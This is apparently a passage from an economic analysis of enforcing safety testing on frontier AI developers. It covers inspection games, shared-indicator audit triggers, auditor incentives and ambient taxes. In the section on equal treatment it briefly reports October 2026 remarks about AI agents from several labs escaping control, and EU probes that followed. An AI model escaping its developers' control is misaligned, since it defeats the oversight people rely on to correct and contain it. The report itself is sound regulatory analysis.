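With the indicator, doubling the fine F from 10 to 20 raises compliance, whereas in the basic game it left compliance at 0.70. A violator now needs to face only a 10% chance of an audit, so 1 − p⁴ = 0.10 and compliance is about 0.974. Violations halve, from 0.27 to 0.13 per round, and the trigger fires in only 0.6% of rounds.

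In the basic game, developers had to comply just often enough to keep the regulator undecided about auditing, so their compliance rate depended only on the regulator's costs and benefits. Once the regulator has read the indicator, it decides to audit everyone or no one, and each developer is instead uncertain about what its rivals will do. If the fine rises, a developer will still consider violating only if an audit becomes less likely, which requires its rivals to comply more often.

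Franckx contrasts this with the traditional case for high fines, made by the economist Gary Becker in 1968, that they let the authorities catch fewer offenders and still get the same level of compliance. In Franckx's model, a higher fine raises compliance. The regulator is also better off, as long as it would rather have a developer comply unprompted than catch it violating.

The cost of an audit now affects compliance only by changing the threshold, so compliance changes in steps. At any cost between 2 and 4, the regulator audits once there are two violators, and compliance stays at 0.946. At a cost of 4.5, the regulator would wait for three violators, and compliance would fall to 0.79.

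If an audit cost less than 2, the regulator would be willing to audit all five developers to find a single violator. Any violator would then be certain to be fined, so all five would comply and the regulator would never have to audit. Franckx's mixed solution therefore applies only when b exceeds Δ/n. On these assumptions, cutting the cost of an audit from 3 to 1.9 would do more than doubling the fine. But the regulator would have to keep paying for an indicator that never showed a violation, and it might be tempted to stop paying.

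### Why the number of developers matters

The indicator works less well in a large industry. With 25 developers, the regulator waits for eight violators before it audits, and compliance falls to about 0.80. Only the number of developers changes in the table; the costs and the fine stay the same.

| Developers | Violators needed to start audits | Compliance | Violations per round | Violations per round without the indicator |
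|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.946 | 0.27 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.956 | 0.26 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.860 | 0.98 | 2.1 |
| 15 | 5 | 0.831 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 25 | 8 | 0.797 | 5.1 | 7.5 |
| 101 | 31 | 0.742 | 26 | 30 |

In a large group, the share of violators stays close to its average each round. If developers violated 10% of the time, an industry of 101 would almost never produce the 31 violations that start the audits, and one developer's choice would hardly change the odds. Developers would therefore violate more often, until the average came close enough to 30% for audits to start fairly often. As n grows, compliance returns to 0.70, the rate without any indicator, because no single developer has much effect on the total.

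The difference in audit risk between violators and compliant developers shrinks in the same way. With 25 developers, a violator still faces a 20% chance of an audit, but a compliant developer now faces about 10%, so violating only doubles the risk.

Compliance falls unevenly as the number of developers grows, because the threshold has to be a whole number. Adding a sixth developer raises compliance slightly, since audits still start at two violators and each developer has one more rival who might be the second. Adding a seventh raises the threshold to three, and the expected number of violations almost quadruples.

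Ball and Ramakrishnan's estimate of five to ten American companies at the frontier lies in the range where these jumps are largest. A legal definition that included one or two more companies could noticeably weaken the trigger, even if those companies were at least as careful as the rest. Also counting the many businesses that build products on other companies' models would weaken it further.

### Exact measurement

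The predictions depend on assumptions that suit some industries better than others. The assumption that the regulator can measure the total exactly probably fits frontier AI worst. In Franckx's model, a firm's emissions depend only on whether it installed the cleaner technology, not on chance, so the agency can work out from the total how many firms complied.

No current measure of the AI industry counts violations. Training compute is the easiest quantity to add up, but even that is uncertain. The EU's guidelines accept compute estimates within a 30% margin of error, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. A report for the European Commission's research centre, *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, discusses the problem of verifying training runs, including undeclared ones.

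Outsiders know even less. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing capacity of five leading developers at the end of 2025, in units equivalent to one Nvidia H100 chip. The 90% range for Google DeepMind runs from about 1.0 million to 2.5 million. That range spans about 1.5 million, more than the central estimate of 1.2 million for Anthropic. An outsider with only the industry total could not tell whether a company of Anthropic's size had dropped out of it.

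A regulator could demand better figures, but even an exact compute total would not show whether developers had skipped tests. Incident counts are closer to the indicator the model assumes, but they are noisy.

Franckx also assumes that an audit always finds a violation if there is one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that auditing could become box-ticking or fall behind changes in the industry, and that loose standards would let companies shop around for a favourable opinion. It proposes an institution that would accredit auditors and could fine those who seriously broke the standards.

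Compliance in the five-developer example is sensitive to how reliably audits catch violations. If audits catch 80% of the violations they examine, compliance falls only from 0.946 to 0.93, but at 70% it falls to 0.74. Below 75%, two violators no longer justify the cost of the audits, so the regulator audits only when there are at least three.

### Violations that differ in size

In the model, a developer either complies or doesn't, but safety testing is more a matter of degree. A developer might run most of the required tests and skip the slowest, or run them all and fix only some of the problems. Two developers that each skipped half of the work could look to the regulator like a single violator.

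The assumption is doubtful for AI, but dropping it may not weaken the model much. Franckx (2004) finds in *Marginal Deterrence Through Ambient Environmental Inspections* that when an agency permanently monitors total pollution, a polluter's chance of an inspection rises with the size of its violation. Even a flat fine can then give polluters a reason to keep their violations small. He reaches the same result about inspections in *Ambient environmental inspections eliminate the need for marginal deterrence*, which uses just two levels of violation. This would hold for AI only if more serious neglect moved the indicator further. It might not, because a developer could skip an important test for years without causing an incident.

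### Developers that are not alike

The assumption that developers are identical also fits the AI industry poorly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had nearly three times as much computing capacity as SpaceXAI at the end of 2025. Developers of such different sizes probably have different compliance costs. They would also face different fines under a law like the EU's, which ties the maximum fine to a company's turnover.

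Differences in size would also break the rule that the regulator audits everyone or no one. Suppose that catching the largest developer is worth 20 to the regulator, because its models have the most users, and catching any of the other four is worth 10. If the indicator shows one violation and all five developers are equally likely to be responsible, auditing the largest is worth 4 on average and auditing any of the others is worth 2. Each audit costs 3, so the regulator would audit only the largest developer. That developer would then have more reason to comply, and the others would have less to fear from a single violation.

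### Competition

Franckx's model assumes that firms do not interact in any market, either as buyers of the same inputs or as sellers to the same customers. This assumption is plainly false for frontier AI developers.

Developers compete for chips and even rent them to one another. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of another for up to $15 billion a year. It names Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely causes of a roughly 30% rise in the price of chip time. Safety tests also need chips, so one developer's expansion can make compliance more expensive for the others. If chip time were the entire cost of complying, a 30% rise would raise c from 2 to 2.6 and lower compliance from 0.946 to 0.93.

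Competition for customers could matter more. OpenAI's safety framework has a clause about what the company might do if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Critics singled out the clause when the framework was updated (Fortune, 2025). In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its models' abilities far outstripped safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said there was little sense in making such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

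If these companies mean what they say, complying costs more when rivals don't. Suppose a compliant developer pays 2 for its tests and loses 3 in sales for each rival that skips them. Compliance falls only modestly, from 0.946 to 0.91. But a much worse outcome also becomes possible, in which all five developers violate. The regulator audits and fines each of them 10, and none would gain by complying alone, which would cost 14. This can't happen in Franckx's original game, where a firm always complies if it is certain to be fined for violating. To rule it out here, the regulator would need a fine above 14 or a way to limit what violators gain at compliant developers' expense.

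### Equal treatment

The regulator in the model audits all developers at once. It could instead audit them one after another and stop when it had found as many violators as the indicator showed. Franckx (2001), in *Ambient environmental inspections followed by sequential firm inspections*, shows that sequential auditing is always better for the regulator if inspections can follow each other quickly and if we ignore the principle that a regulator should not discriminate between firms.

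In the running example, suppose one of the five developers has violated and the regulator audits them in random order. It finds the violator after three audits on average, at a cost of 9, which is less than the 10 that catching the violator is worth to the regulator. The regulator would now pursue even a single violation, so any violator would be certain to pay the fine and all five developers would comply.

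Franckx (2001) finds in *Ambient environmental monitoring, sequential firm inspections and time-decreasing benefits of inspection* that auditing one by one is better only if delay does little to reduce the benefit of catching a violator. If that benefit fell by 1 with each earlier audit, it would average 8 in the example, less than the audits' cost of 9, and the regulator would go back to ignoring a single violation. An audit of an AI developer could take weeks, so a company later in the sequence might have replaced the model in question before its audit began.

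Auditing in sequence also means that some compliant developers are audited while others are not, purely because of their place in the queue. A public lottery might satisfy a court that this was fair.

Regulators already single out developers when they know whom to suspect. In October 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the EU's commissioner for digital technologies, spoke of incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had escaped control. The AI Office sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Punto Informatico (*Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the European Commission now plans formal proceedings against those two companies, possibly as early as December (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). Both had disclosed their incidents themselves,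 so the Commission did not need to audit the whole industry to find out whose agents were responsible.

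## What the regulator can bind itself to do, and what auditors are paid for

The compliance rate of 0.946 in the five-developer example assumes that the regulator reads the indicator in every round, but nothing in the model makes it do so. Reading costs money, and when developers comply this often, the reading nearly always shows that audits are not worth their cost. In the 2001 paper, which covers any number of firms, Franckx points out that if firms believe the agency is monitoring pollution, they may comply so often that the agency would rather stop monitoring.

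Suppose reading the indicator costs a = 1 and each violation does extra harm D = 20. The regulator's cost per round is then the harm plus its spending on reading and audits, minus the benefit Δ = 10 for each violator it catches. The other values are unchanged (c = 2, F = 10, b = 3). The numbers are invented, so the comparison between cases matters more than the figures themselves.

### Four cases and their costs

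Suppose first that the regulator can bind itself to audit rates. It ignores the indicator and audits each developer with a probability just above c/F = 0.20. All five comply, so the only cost is the audits, 5 × 0.20 × 3 = 3.

If the regulator can bind itself only to reading the indicator, developers know that it will read the indicator, but it still decides afterwards whether to audit. This case gives 0.946. The five developers commit 0.27 violations per round on average, which do harm of 5.4. Reading costs 1 and audits cost 0.4. Subtracting the 0.5 that catching violators is worth leaves a total loss of about 6.3.

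A regulator that cannot commit in advance will read the indicator only when the expected benefit exceeds the cost. At a compliance rate of 0.946, two or more developers violate in only 2.6% of rounds, and the audits in such a round bring in about 5.6 more than they cost. Reading the indicator is therefore worth about 0.15 per round (0.026 × 5.6), but it costs 1. The regulator would stop reading it, and developers would violate more.

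Each developer's probability of complying settles at about 0.858. Two or more developers then violate in 15% of rounds, and audits in those rounds bring in about 6.6 more than they cost. Reading the indicator therefore gains about 1 per round, almost exactly what it costs, so the regulator is willing to read in some rounds and do nothing in the rest. To keep developers indifferent between complying and violating, it must give a violator a 20% chance of an audit. When the regulator reads, it audits a violator only if at least one of the other four developers also violates. The probability of that is 1 − 0.858⁴, or 46%, so the regulator reads in 0.20/0.46 of rounds, or about 44%.

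Without any indicator, the game goes back to a compliance rate of 0.70 and 1.5 violations per round, which do harm of 30.

| What the regulator can bind itself to | Compliance | Harm | Reading | Audits | Benefit of catches | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit rates | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Reading the indicator | 0.946 | 5.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 6.3 |
| Nothing | 0.858 | 14.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 14.2 |
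| Nothing, and no indicator | 0.70 | 30.0 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 30.0 |

In the last two rows, the regulator's spending exactly equals the benefit of its catches, because otherwise it would audit more or less. The two cancel out, which leaves only the harm.

Promising to read the indicator saves the regulator 7.9 per round and adds less than 0.6 to its spending on reading. Even without the promise, having the indicator available halves the regulator's cost, but only if the indicator is cheap. In the example, a regulator that cannot commit would never read an indicator that cost more than about 4.3, and compliance would stay at 0.70.

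Full commitment allows a lower cost than the 3 in the top row. A regulator could promise to read the indicator every round and audit all five developers at the first sign of a violation. All five would then comply, and the regulator would pay only for the reading, which costs 1. But this requires an indicator that counts violations exactly, whereas random audits need no indicator.

### What a higher fine does in each case

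Franckx wrote three versions of the model that differ mainly in what the agency can promise, and the fine plays a different part in each. Franckx (2002), in *Ambient environmental inspections and commitment towards enforcement policies*, lets the agency commit both to monitoring and to its inspection rates. High fines then make the agency prefer not to monitor. In the example, random audits cost 30/F, which falls from 3 to 1.5 when the fine doubles to 20. Once the fine exceeds 30, they cost less than the 1 that it takes to read the indicator every round. (A regulator that could also bind itself to reading at random, in just over c/F of rounds, would pay less still, so the result depends on treating monitoring as all or nothing.)

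If the agency can commit only to monitoring, higher fines make monitoring more attractive. Doubling the fine raises compliance to 0.974 and cuts the cost from 6.3 to 3.6. Without the indicator, the cost is 30 at either fine, so the indicator reduces the cost by more when the fine is higher.

If the regulator cannot commit to anything, doubling the fine from 10 to 20 leaves compliance at 0.858 and the cost at 14.2. The regulator just reads half as often, in 22% of rounds instead of 44%. The same thing happens in the basic game, except that there the regulator cuts back on audits. A legislature that raises fines to improve compliance therefore needs to know whether anyone can hold the regulator to its monitoring.

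### Three ranges of the fine without commitment

Franckx shows that an agency that cannot commit in advance behaves differently at low, middle and high fines. For the five developers, fines of about 2.10 and 4.36 separate these ranges.

| Fine | What the regulator does | Compliance | Cost per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 2.10 | Reads in some rounds, audits everyone without reading in the others | 0.47 | 41 |
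| 2.10 to 4.36 | Reads in every round | Rises from 0.47 to 0.86 | Falls from 41 to 14 |
| Above 4.36 | Reads in some rounds, does nothing in the others | 0.86 | 14 |

In the lowest range, the fine barely exceeds the cost of complying, so only a near-certain audit deters anyone. At a fine of 2.05, the chance of an audit has to be about 98%. A regulator that reads the indicator first will sometimes find only one violator and let that developer go, which is enough to make violating worthwhile. Compliance then drops to 0.47, where violations are so common that auditing everyone without a reading is as good for the regulator as paying for one, and it can mix the two.

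The regulator's cost of 41 is higher than the 30 it would face with no indicator, because it can use a good reading as a reason to skip audits. The indicator leaves the regulator worse off until the fine reaches about 2.44.

In the middle range, raising the fine improves compliance, as it does for a regulator that has promised to read. At a fine of 3, compliance is 0.76 and the cost is 22. Above 4.36, developers would comply so often under constant reading that the regulator would no longer want to pay for it, and raising the fine further has no effect. The regulator would therefore choose any fine of at least 4.36.

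Franckx notes that limits such as a firm's assets may rule out a fine that high. *Weak Enforcement of Environmental Policies* finds that when an agency does not know how much a firm could pay, fines and the probability of investigation are both too low, and more so if the agency cannot commit to an investigation strategy. Frontier AI developers have large revenues, so a statutory cap is more likely than their assets to limit the fine. California's $1 million cap is below even the lowest range.

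### Where the benefit of catching a violator comes from

A regulator without commitment audits only because it values catching violators, so the outcome depends heavily on Δ. Suppose the regulator valued each catch at 16 instead of 10. Auditing all five developers would cost 15, so catching a single violator would now justify it. Compliance without commitment would rise from 0.858 to about 0.93, and harm would fall by about half, from 14.2 to 6.9. Placing a higher value on catching violators can therefore partly make up for a lack of commitment.

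Franckx's readings of Δ have different practical implications. If Δ is the value of forcing a violator to comply, it depends on the regulator's legal powers and speed. Forcing a developer to run its tests after it has released the model may prevent little of the harm. If Δ comes from career prospects or professional pride, the agency's management can change it, for example by promoting staff who find violations.

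A large enough bonus for catching violations could push Δ above D, a case that Franckx's assumptions rule out. The agency would then have a reason to let violations happen, for example by keeping its monitoring secret.

### Paying auditors for what they catch

*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) finds that paying a bounty for each violation can destroy good auditing, although it seems an obvious way to raise Δ and so apply the result above. The paper's model is specific to AI and concerns how well auditors audit more than how often.

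In the model, a government requires AI companies to use private auditors. Each auditor chooses whether to invest in good tools and staff. A high-quality auditor detects unsafe development 60% of the time in the main example and loses 1. A low-quality auditor detects nothing and breaks even. The government cannot tell the two types apart, so paying both the same amount would not change whether auditors invest.

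Companies race in pairs to bring a new AI capability to market, and the first to do so wins a large prize. A company that skips safety work develops 1.5 times as fast in the example, but risks a disaster that would lose it the prize. If an auditor catches it, it has to slow to half the speed of a safe company, although it may still win. Without effective auditors, companies learn to be safe only if the risk of disaster is above about 78%, but as a group they would do better by being safe at any risk above about 33%. The paper calls the range between these two figures the dilemma zone, where auditing is most useful.

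Companies see which kind of auditor they have before deciding how to behave. They can be safe always, never, or only under a high-quality auditor.

The government can pay auditors in two ways. "Adversarial incentives" (called bounties in an earlier version of the paper, Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) pay an auditor for each unsafe company it catches. "Vigilant incentives" pay every auditor, but the government takes the money back if it discovers that the auditor missed unsafe behaviour. The table shows an auditor's average profit when the payment is 1.2.

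| Companies' behaviour | Bounty: high quality | Bounty: low quality | Vigilant: high quality | Vigilant: low quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Never safe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a high-quality auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row determines the outcome. Under a bounty, an auditor that invests in quality makes its companies behave safely, so it has paid for its tools but finds no violations and earns no bounty. A larger bounty does not help, because the auditor still catches nothing. Under vigilant incentives, the same auditor keeps its payment because it has missed nothing, while a low-quality auditor loses its payment once the government finds the violations it let through.

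The payment has to cover the extra cost of quality. In this example, if low-quality auditors never detect anything, the payment must exceed 1, which is the difference in profit between the two kinds of auditor. If low-quality auditors caught half of all unsafe behaviour, they would keep their payment more often, so it would have to exceed 1.33.

Bova and colleagues simulate how 50 auditors and 50 companies behave over time when they mostly copy more successful peers and occasionally try something new. Under bounties, auditors stop investing and companies behave as if there were no audits. Auditors and companies that reason ahead would reach the same result. In the dilemma zone, many auditors invest under vigilant incentives, but not all. As the first row shows, a low-quality auditor earns more once every company is safe, so auditors grow complacent and unsafe behaviour can return. Mixing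 the two kinds of payment is also risky, because auditing still works if 10% of the incentives are bounties but collapses at 20%.

Bounties raise compliance in the inspection game but not in Bova and colleagues' model, because the order of moves is different. In the inspection game, a developer has already complied or violated when the regulator decides whether to audit, whereas in Bova and colleagues' model the company sees how much the auditor has invested before it acts. Real audits have elements of both. A developer probably can't predict whether an audit will come this quarter, but it can easily see whether the auditors ask for the right records and understand its models. A bounty may therefore lead a regulator to audit more often without giving it any reason to audit better. It also gives auditors a motive to exaggerate what they find when companies are behaving well.

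Two of the model's conditions may be hard to meet. First, the vigilant scheme weakens when there are only about ten AI companies, the upper end of Ball and Ramakrishnan's estimate for the American frontier. Second, the government has to discover violations that auditors miss by itself. An incident count could help it do so even if the count were too crude to trigger audits, because an incident at a company with a clean audit report is a reason to examine the auditor.

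More auditing is also not always better in this model. A government that audits companies directly, at the same 60% detection rate, deters all unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone but slows companies down where the risk is low. Private auditors cause less of this slowdown because they stop investing when it is unprofitable. That advantage shrinks if a disaster would harm the public as well as the company. The main version of the model leaves out harm to the public, and when Bova and colleagues include enough of it, over-regulation is no longer an important concern.

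The Illinois law uses neither of these schemes, and developers hire their own auditors. Bova and colleagues expect companies to pay more to auditors they think will judge them favourably. If so, the yearly audit will happen on schedule but may not be very thorough, unless the state penalises auditors for what they miss.

### What developers infer when no audits come

The models so far assume that developers know exactly what the regulator can do. In practice, a developer that has not seen an audit for two years may wonder whether the regulator is satisfied or has run out of staff. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov 2026) models this doubt for firms in general, not for AI developers specifically.

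One firm faces one inspector over many periods. The inspector is either constrained and rarely manages an audit, or functioning and able to choose high or low effort. The firm does not know which type it faces, but it sees whether an audit takes place. A few firms always comply, and the rest comply only if it is in their interest. If an audit finds a violation, the relationship ends, as it might if a company lost its licence.

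In the paper's numerical example, the firm starts with even odds that its inspector is constrained. A constrained inspector audits in 2% of periods. A functioning one audits in 20% of periods at low effort and in 80% at high effort. A firm that cared only about the current period would violate if it put the chance of an audit below 22%. Suppose that it knows a functioning inspector would be making a high effort:

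- Before the first period, it expects an audit with probability 41%.
- After one period without an audit, it expects 15%.
- After two, it expects 5%.
- If an audit then takes place and finds nothing, it expects 51%.

Deterrence can be weak even when the inspector has been trying its hardest throughout. Lukyanov calls this a capacity trap and proves that a long enough run without audits leads to it in every equilibrium. The run needed to guarantee the trap is 61 periods for an impatient firm and 575 for one that discounts the future by 10% per period. Most of the 575 periods are needed to guarantee the inspector's high effort. By the paper's formulas, 12 missed audits are enough to make that firm violate. These figures are upper limits, and a firm may stop complying much sooner.

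A clean audit can end the run because it shows that the inspector can act. Audits of compliant companies therefore have some value, although they count as a pure loss in the basic inspection game.

The proof requires a functioning inspector to audit more often than a constrained one, even when the functioning inspector makes little effort. A trigger without a minimum rate of random audits breaks this condition, because a well-staffed regulator and one with no staff both audit nobody while the indicator is below the threshold. A developer that can see the indicator therefore learns nothing about the regulator from the absence of audits, and one that doubted the regulator from the start has no reason to change its mind.

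Such doubts reduce compliance in the five-developer example. Suppose the regulator has promised to read the indicator, but developers think there is a 50% chance that it cannot audit anyone. To deter violations, the trigger then has to fire for 40% of a developer's violations instead of 20%, and compliance falls from 0.946 to 0.88. If developers put the chance above 80%, even a trigger that always fired would not deter them, and all five would violate. A capable regulator would then audit all five and prove them wrong, but only after a round in which nobody ran the safety tests. If the indicator is public and no audits follow when it crosses the threshold, developers can conclude that the regulator is unable or unwilling to act.

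Lukyanov's model fits AI regulation loosely. In the model, detection ends the game, whereas a developer that pays a fine usually stays in business. Lukyanov says that routine penalties would need a different model. The assumption that detection ends the game affects the calculation of when a firm starts to violate, but not the inference from missed audits.

### What would count as commitment

A regulator can announce a high audit rate and then quietly carry out fewer audits. Cochard and colleagues included this temptation in their laboratory experiment and found that polluters' reactions to it depended on whether the agency also checked overall pollution. A promise counts as a commitment only if others can check it and the regulator cannot easily drop it.

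A statutory duty to audit meets both tests if it sets a fixed schedule. Anyone can see whether Illinois's yearly audits have taken place. But in the example, auditing everyone every round costs five times as much as random audits that deter just as well, although in Illinois the developers pay.

Random audits are cheaper but harder to check. If a regulator promised an audit rate of 0.21 and secretly audited at 0.15, an observer would expect 21 audits after 20 rounds with five developers and would see about 15, a gap that chance could easily produce. A public lottery avoids this problem because everyone can see the draw and ask for evidence that the audit took place. Drawing one of the five developers each round gives an audit probability of exactly 0.20, which is enough if the fine is raised slightly above 10. It would also be harder for a regulator to withdraw evaluators stationed inside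 companies unnoticed than to cancel a visit.

A promise to read the indicator is probably the easiest one to write into law. The yearly incident reports due in California and New York come close to such a promise, because officials will have to compile them even in years when they expect to find nothing. In the example, a duty to read the indicator cuts the regulator's cost from 14.2 to 6.3, though a noisy yearly count would reduce it less.

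An earmarked budget instead removes the agency's incentive to save money. If the agency can spend the budget only on audits, cancelling one saves it nothing, so its own cost b is close to zero even though the public still pays. Franckx notes that the difference between commitment and no commitment would disappear if inspections cost the agency nothing. The fee that New York will charge large developers could provide such a budget if the law reserved it for audits. But the agency's staff could still prefer easier work, and a later legislature could redirect the money.

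Published rules can also commit a regulator to how it will act after an audit. *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment* (Ahmadzadeh, 2026) studies a principal that sets requirements and pays for inspections. If the principal can fully commit to its rules, it inspects some agents at random and rewards them when the inspection confirms that they reported truthfully. An AI regulator could similarly publish a rule that lowers the fine for developers that report their own violations. Developers would have to trust the regulator not to use their reports against them.

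Where the law imposes no such duty, a regulator's reputation may partly substitute for it. In *Ambient environmental inspections in repeated enforcement games*, Franckx (2001) finds that an agency facing the same polluter repeatedly can obtain partial compliance without ever imposing a penalty, even where a single round would produce no compliance. The few frontier AI companies will deal with the same regulators for years, which makes reputation more effective. The European Commission may evaluate a model but never has to, so it will depend on its reputation more than Illinois will.

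## When the signal does not show who broke the rule

Even when a regulator keeps every promise, developers can free-ride on their rivals' compliance if the indicator shows only the industry's total. Each developer that complies helps keep the reading low, which makes it safer for the others to violate the rule.

The equilibrium Franckx solved, in which each of the five developers complies with probability 0.946, already accounts for this temptation. But the developers need not behave alike, and they could settle into a pattern in which one of them always violates the rule.

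### The lone violator

The earlier example, with its trigger fixed at two violations, has such a pattern. Developer A skips its tests, and the other four comply because a second violation would bring audits on all five. If a statute fixes the trigger and forbids audits below it, this pattern can last indefinitely. No other number of violators is stable if developers don't choose at random. If there are none, any developer could save 2 by violating. If there are two or more, each violator loses 10 and could reduce that loss to 2 by complying. A statutory trigger set at m violations can let m − 1 developers violate without being audited, so a law that covered 25 developers and started audits at eight violations could leave seven permanently untested.

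The lone violator does harm of 20 per round, based on the earlier figure for the harm from one violation. That is less than the 30 without any indicator, but nearly four times the 5.4 in the symmetric equilibrium.

The model does not determine which developer becomes A. It may be the one with the highest cost of complying, or the first to skip its tests, because the others do better to comply once they expect a reading of one. The five could also agree to take turns, each skipping its tests every fifth round.

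All this depends on the ban on auditing a single suspect. If A violates in every round, a regulator that has worked out the pattern can audit A alone at a cost of 3 for a benefit of 10. A would then pay the fine, so it would do better to comply.

The regulator doesn't have to be certain of its suspect, only to put the chance above the 30% at which an audit pays. Four equally likely suspects have a 25% chance each, so the regulator leaves them alone. Three have 33% each, and auditing all three is worthwhile. A whistleblower's tip that rules out two of the five companies would therefore be enough to end the lone violator's immunity. The symmetric equilibrium survives the change in the law, because there the reading gives no reason to suspect one developer more than another. (A minimum rate of random audits would also put A at risk, without any need for suspicion.)

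### Making everyone pay for the total

The regulator could also stop looking for the culprit and charge every developer for the industry's total. Segerson (1985), in *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control*, worked out such a scheme for farms that drain into the same stream, and published a better-known article on it in 1988. Economists call it an ambient tax. If X is the reading and T the target, each polluter pays

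t(X − T) + K when X is above T, and

t(X − T) when X is at or below T.

Here t is a rate per unit and K is a fixed penalty. When the reading is below the target, the formula gives a negative number, so the polluter receives a subsidy.

For the five developers, the tax could have a target of zero violations, t = 3 and no fixed penalty. A developer that skips its tests then saves 2 but adds 3 to its own tax bill, however many others skip theirs. Each developer therefore complies whatever it expects the others to do, so there is no free-riding, nobody pays any tax and the regulator audits no one.

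A fixed penalty alone is less dependable because it is stable for all five developers to comply, but also for all five to violate. With t = 0 and K = 10, a developer that violates while the other four comply saves 2 and loses 10. But after one violation all five owe the penalty anyway, so each of the other four saves 2 by skipping its tests too.

Segerson's main concern was chance. A stream can be dirty after heavy rain even if every farmer has been careful, and AI developers that run every test can still have accidents. Suppose the reading exceeds the target in 10% of rounds when all five developers comply and in 30% when one violates. If complying costs each developer 2 per round, the fixed penalty has to exceed 2/(0.30 − 0.10) = 10 to deter a violation. With a penalty of 10, each developer still pays an average of 1 per round in penalties when all five comply, half of what it spends on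 complying.

An ambient tax can bring in far more than the harm done. A regulator that didn't know the cost of complying could set t at the full harm of 20. Each of the five developers would then pay 20 for a single violation, or 100 in total. Splitting one bill of 20 among them would make the total equal the harm, but the violator would pay only 4. That is enough to deter violations here because complying costs 2. With 25 developers, each would pay only 0.8, and everyone would violate.

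The economist Bengt Holmström studied this difficulty in 1982 for teams in which only the joint result is visible. As Alpízar, Requate and Schram (2004) explain in *Collective versus Random Fining*, under fairly general conditions no scheme that balances its budget can lead risk-neutral members to the efficient outcome. Each member takes full account of the effects of its choices only if it bears all of them. If five members each bear the whole harm, together they pay for it five times over, so someone outside the group has to keep the surplus. Segerson saw no reason why environmental payments had to match the damage, so the ambient tax could avoid the problem.

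A government could also hold the tax back as a threat. In Segerson and Wu (2003), *Nonpoint Pollution Control*, farmers first get a chance to meet a water-quality target voluntarily. If they miss it, the regulator learns what it needs to know about each farm and imposes a permanent ambient tax. Suppose a single farmer saves 2 this year by doing nothing and discounts the future by 10% a year. A permanent tax bill above 0.2 a year is then enough to make the farmer meet the target at once.

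With several farmers, the regulator faces a trade-off in choosing the cutoff above which pollution is taxed. A cutoff below the target makes the threat stronger, because farmers owe tax even after they have brought pollution down to the target. But the more each farmer stands to lose, the more willing it is to make up for a neighbour who does too little, and the neighbour can exploit this. Setting the cutoff at the target stops this free-riding, but then an outcome in which nobody makes any effort also becomes stable. Segerson and Wu find that a retroactive tax can solve both problems. An industry-wide trigger for new duties on AI developers would probably involve the same trade-off, and legislatures are often reluctant to pass retroactive laws.

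Governments have used milder versions of the idea. *Nonpoint Source Pollution Taxes and Excessive Tax Burden* (Karp, 1998) mentions two examples from Florida. The Everglades Forever Act raises a land tax if total phosphorus does not fall, and a policy for Lake Okeechobee taxes dairies if water quality goals are not met.

### Objections to collective payment

Rio (2008), in *Reducing nonpoint source pollution*, argues that a collective penalty raises a legal problem because it punishes the innocent with the guilty. It may also discourage compliance, since a farmer who did everything right and still had to pay may not bother next time. Some jurisdictions prohibit collective taxes for this reason, according to Spaeter (2008), *Efficacité des instruments économiques dans le cadre de la pollution d'origine agricole*. Franckx's design meets part of the objection by using the shared reading only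 to start individual inspections. A compliant developer may still be audited, but it never pays for somebody else's violation.

A regulator could also let companies opt out of being charged for the group's total. Millock, Sunding and Zilberman (2002), in *Regulating pollution with endogenous monitoring*, propose taxes that depend on whether a polluter has installed a device that measures its own emissions. An AI regulator could similarly charge developers that agree to continuous monitoring only for their own violations, and charge the rest for the total. Careful developers would gain the most from accepting.

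Collusion under an ambient tax can make developers too cautious. If each of five developers pays 20 for every violation in the group, together they save 100 by preventing one. They would therefore spend up to 100 to avoid harm of 20, perhaps by holding back useful models. Suter, in *Experiments on Damage-Based Ambient Taxes for Nonpoint Source Polluters*, found this pattern in the laboratory. Emissions were close to the social optimum when participants could not communicate and well below it when they could. Scaling down the tax restored efficiency, but a regulator would first have to know whether companies were cooperating. Millock and Salanié (2005), in *Nonpoint Source Pollution When Polluters Might Cooperate*, extend the theory to polluters that may or may not cooperate.

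For safety testing, too much caution is arguably less dangerous than too little. Colluding developers would take turns breaking the rule under the all-or-none trigger, whereas the ambient tax gives them a reason to watch one another.

The bills could also exceed what a company can pay. At a rate of t = 20, each developer would owe 100 in a round where all five violated. Threatening to collect more than a company owns does not deter it any further. If the regulator knows roughly what compliance costs, it can set a much lower rate. At t = 3, the largest possible bill is 15, and complying is still the better choice.

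Karp replies that if the regulator adjusts the tax rate until pollution reaches the target, companies have a reason to keep the rate down, and this reason is stronger under an ambient tax, where each company pays the rate on everyone's pollution. In an invented case, five firms each emit one unit at the target, a fixed tax of 10 per unit would hold them there, and they discount the future by 10% per period. Suppose the regulator raises the rate by 0.18 per period for each unit above the target. By Karp's formulas, the ambient tax settles at 1 per unit, so each firm pays 5 for the five units. A tax on each firm's own emissions settles at 8.2 per unit, so each firm pays 8.2 for its one unit. If the regulator adjusts the rate half as fast, each firm pays more under the ambient tax (27.5) than under the individual one (9.1).

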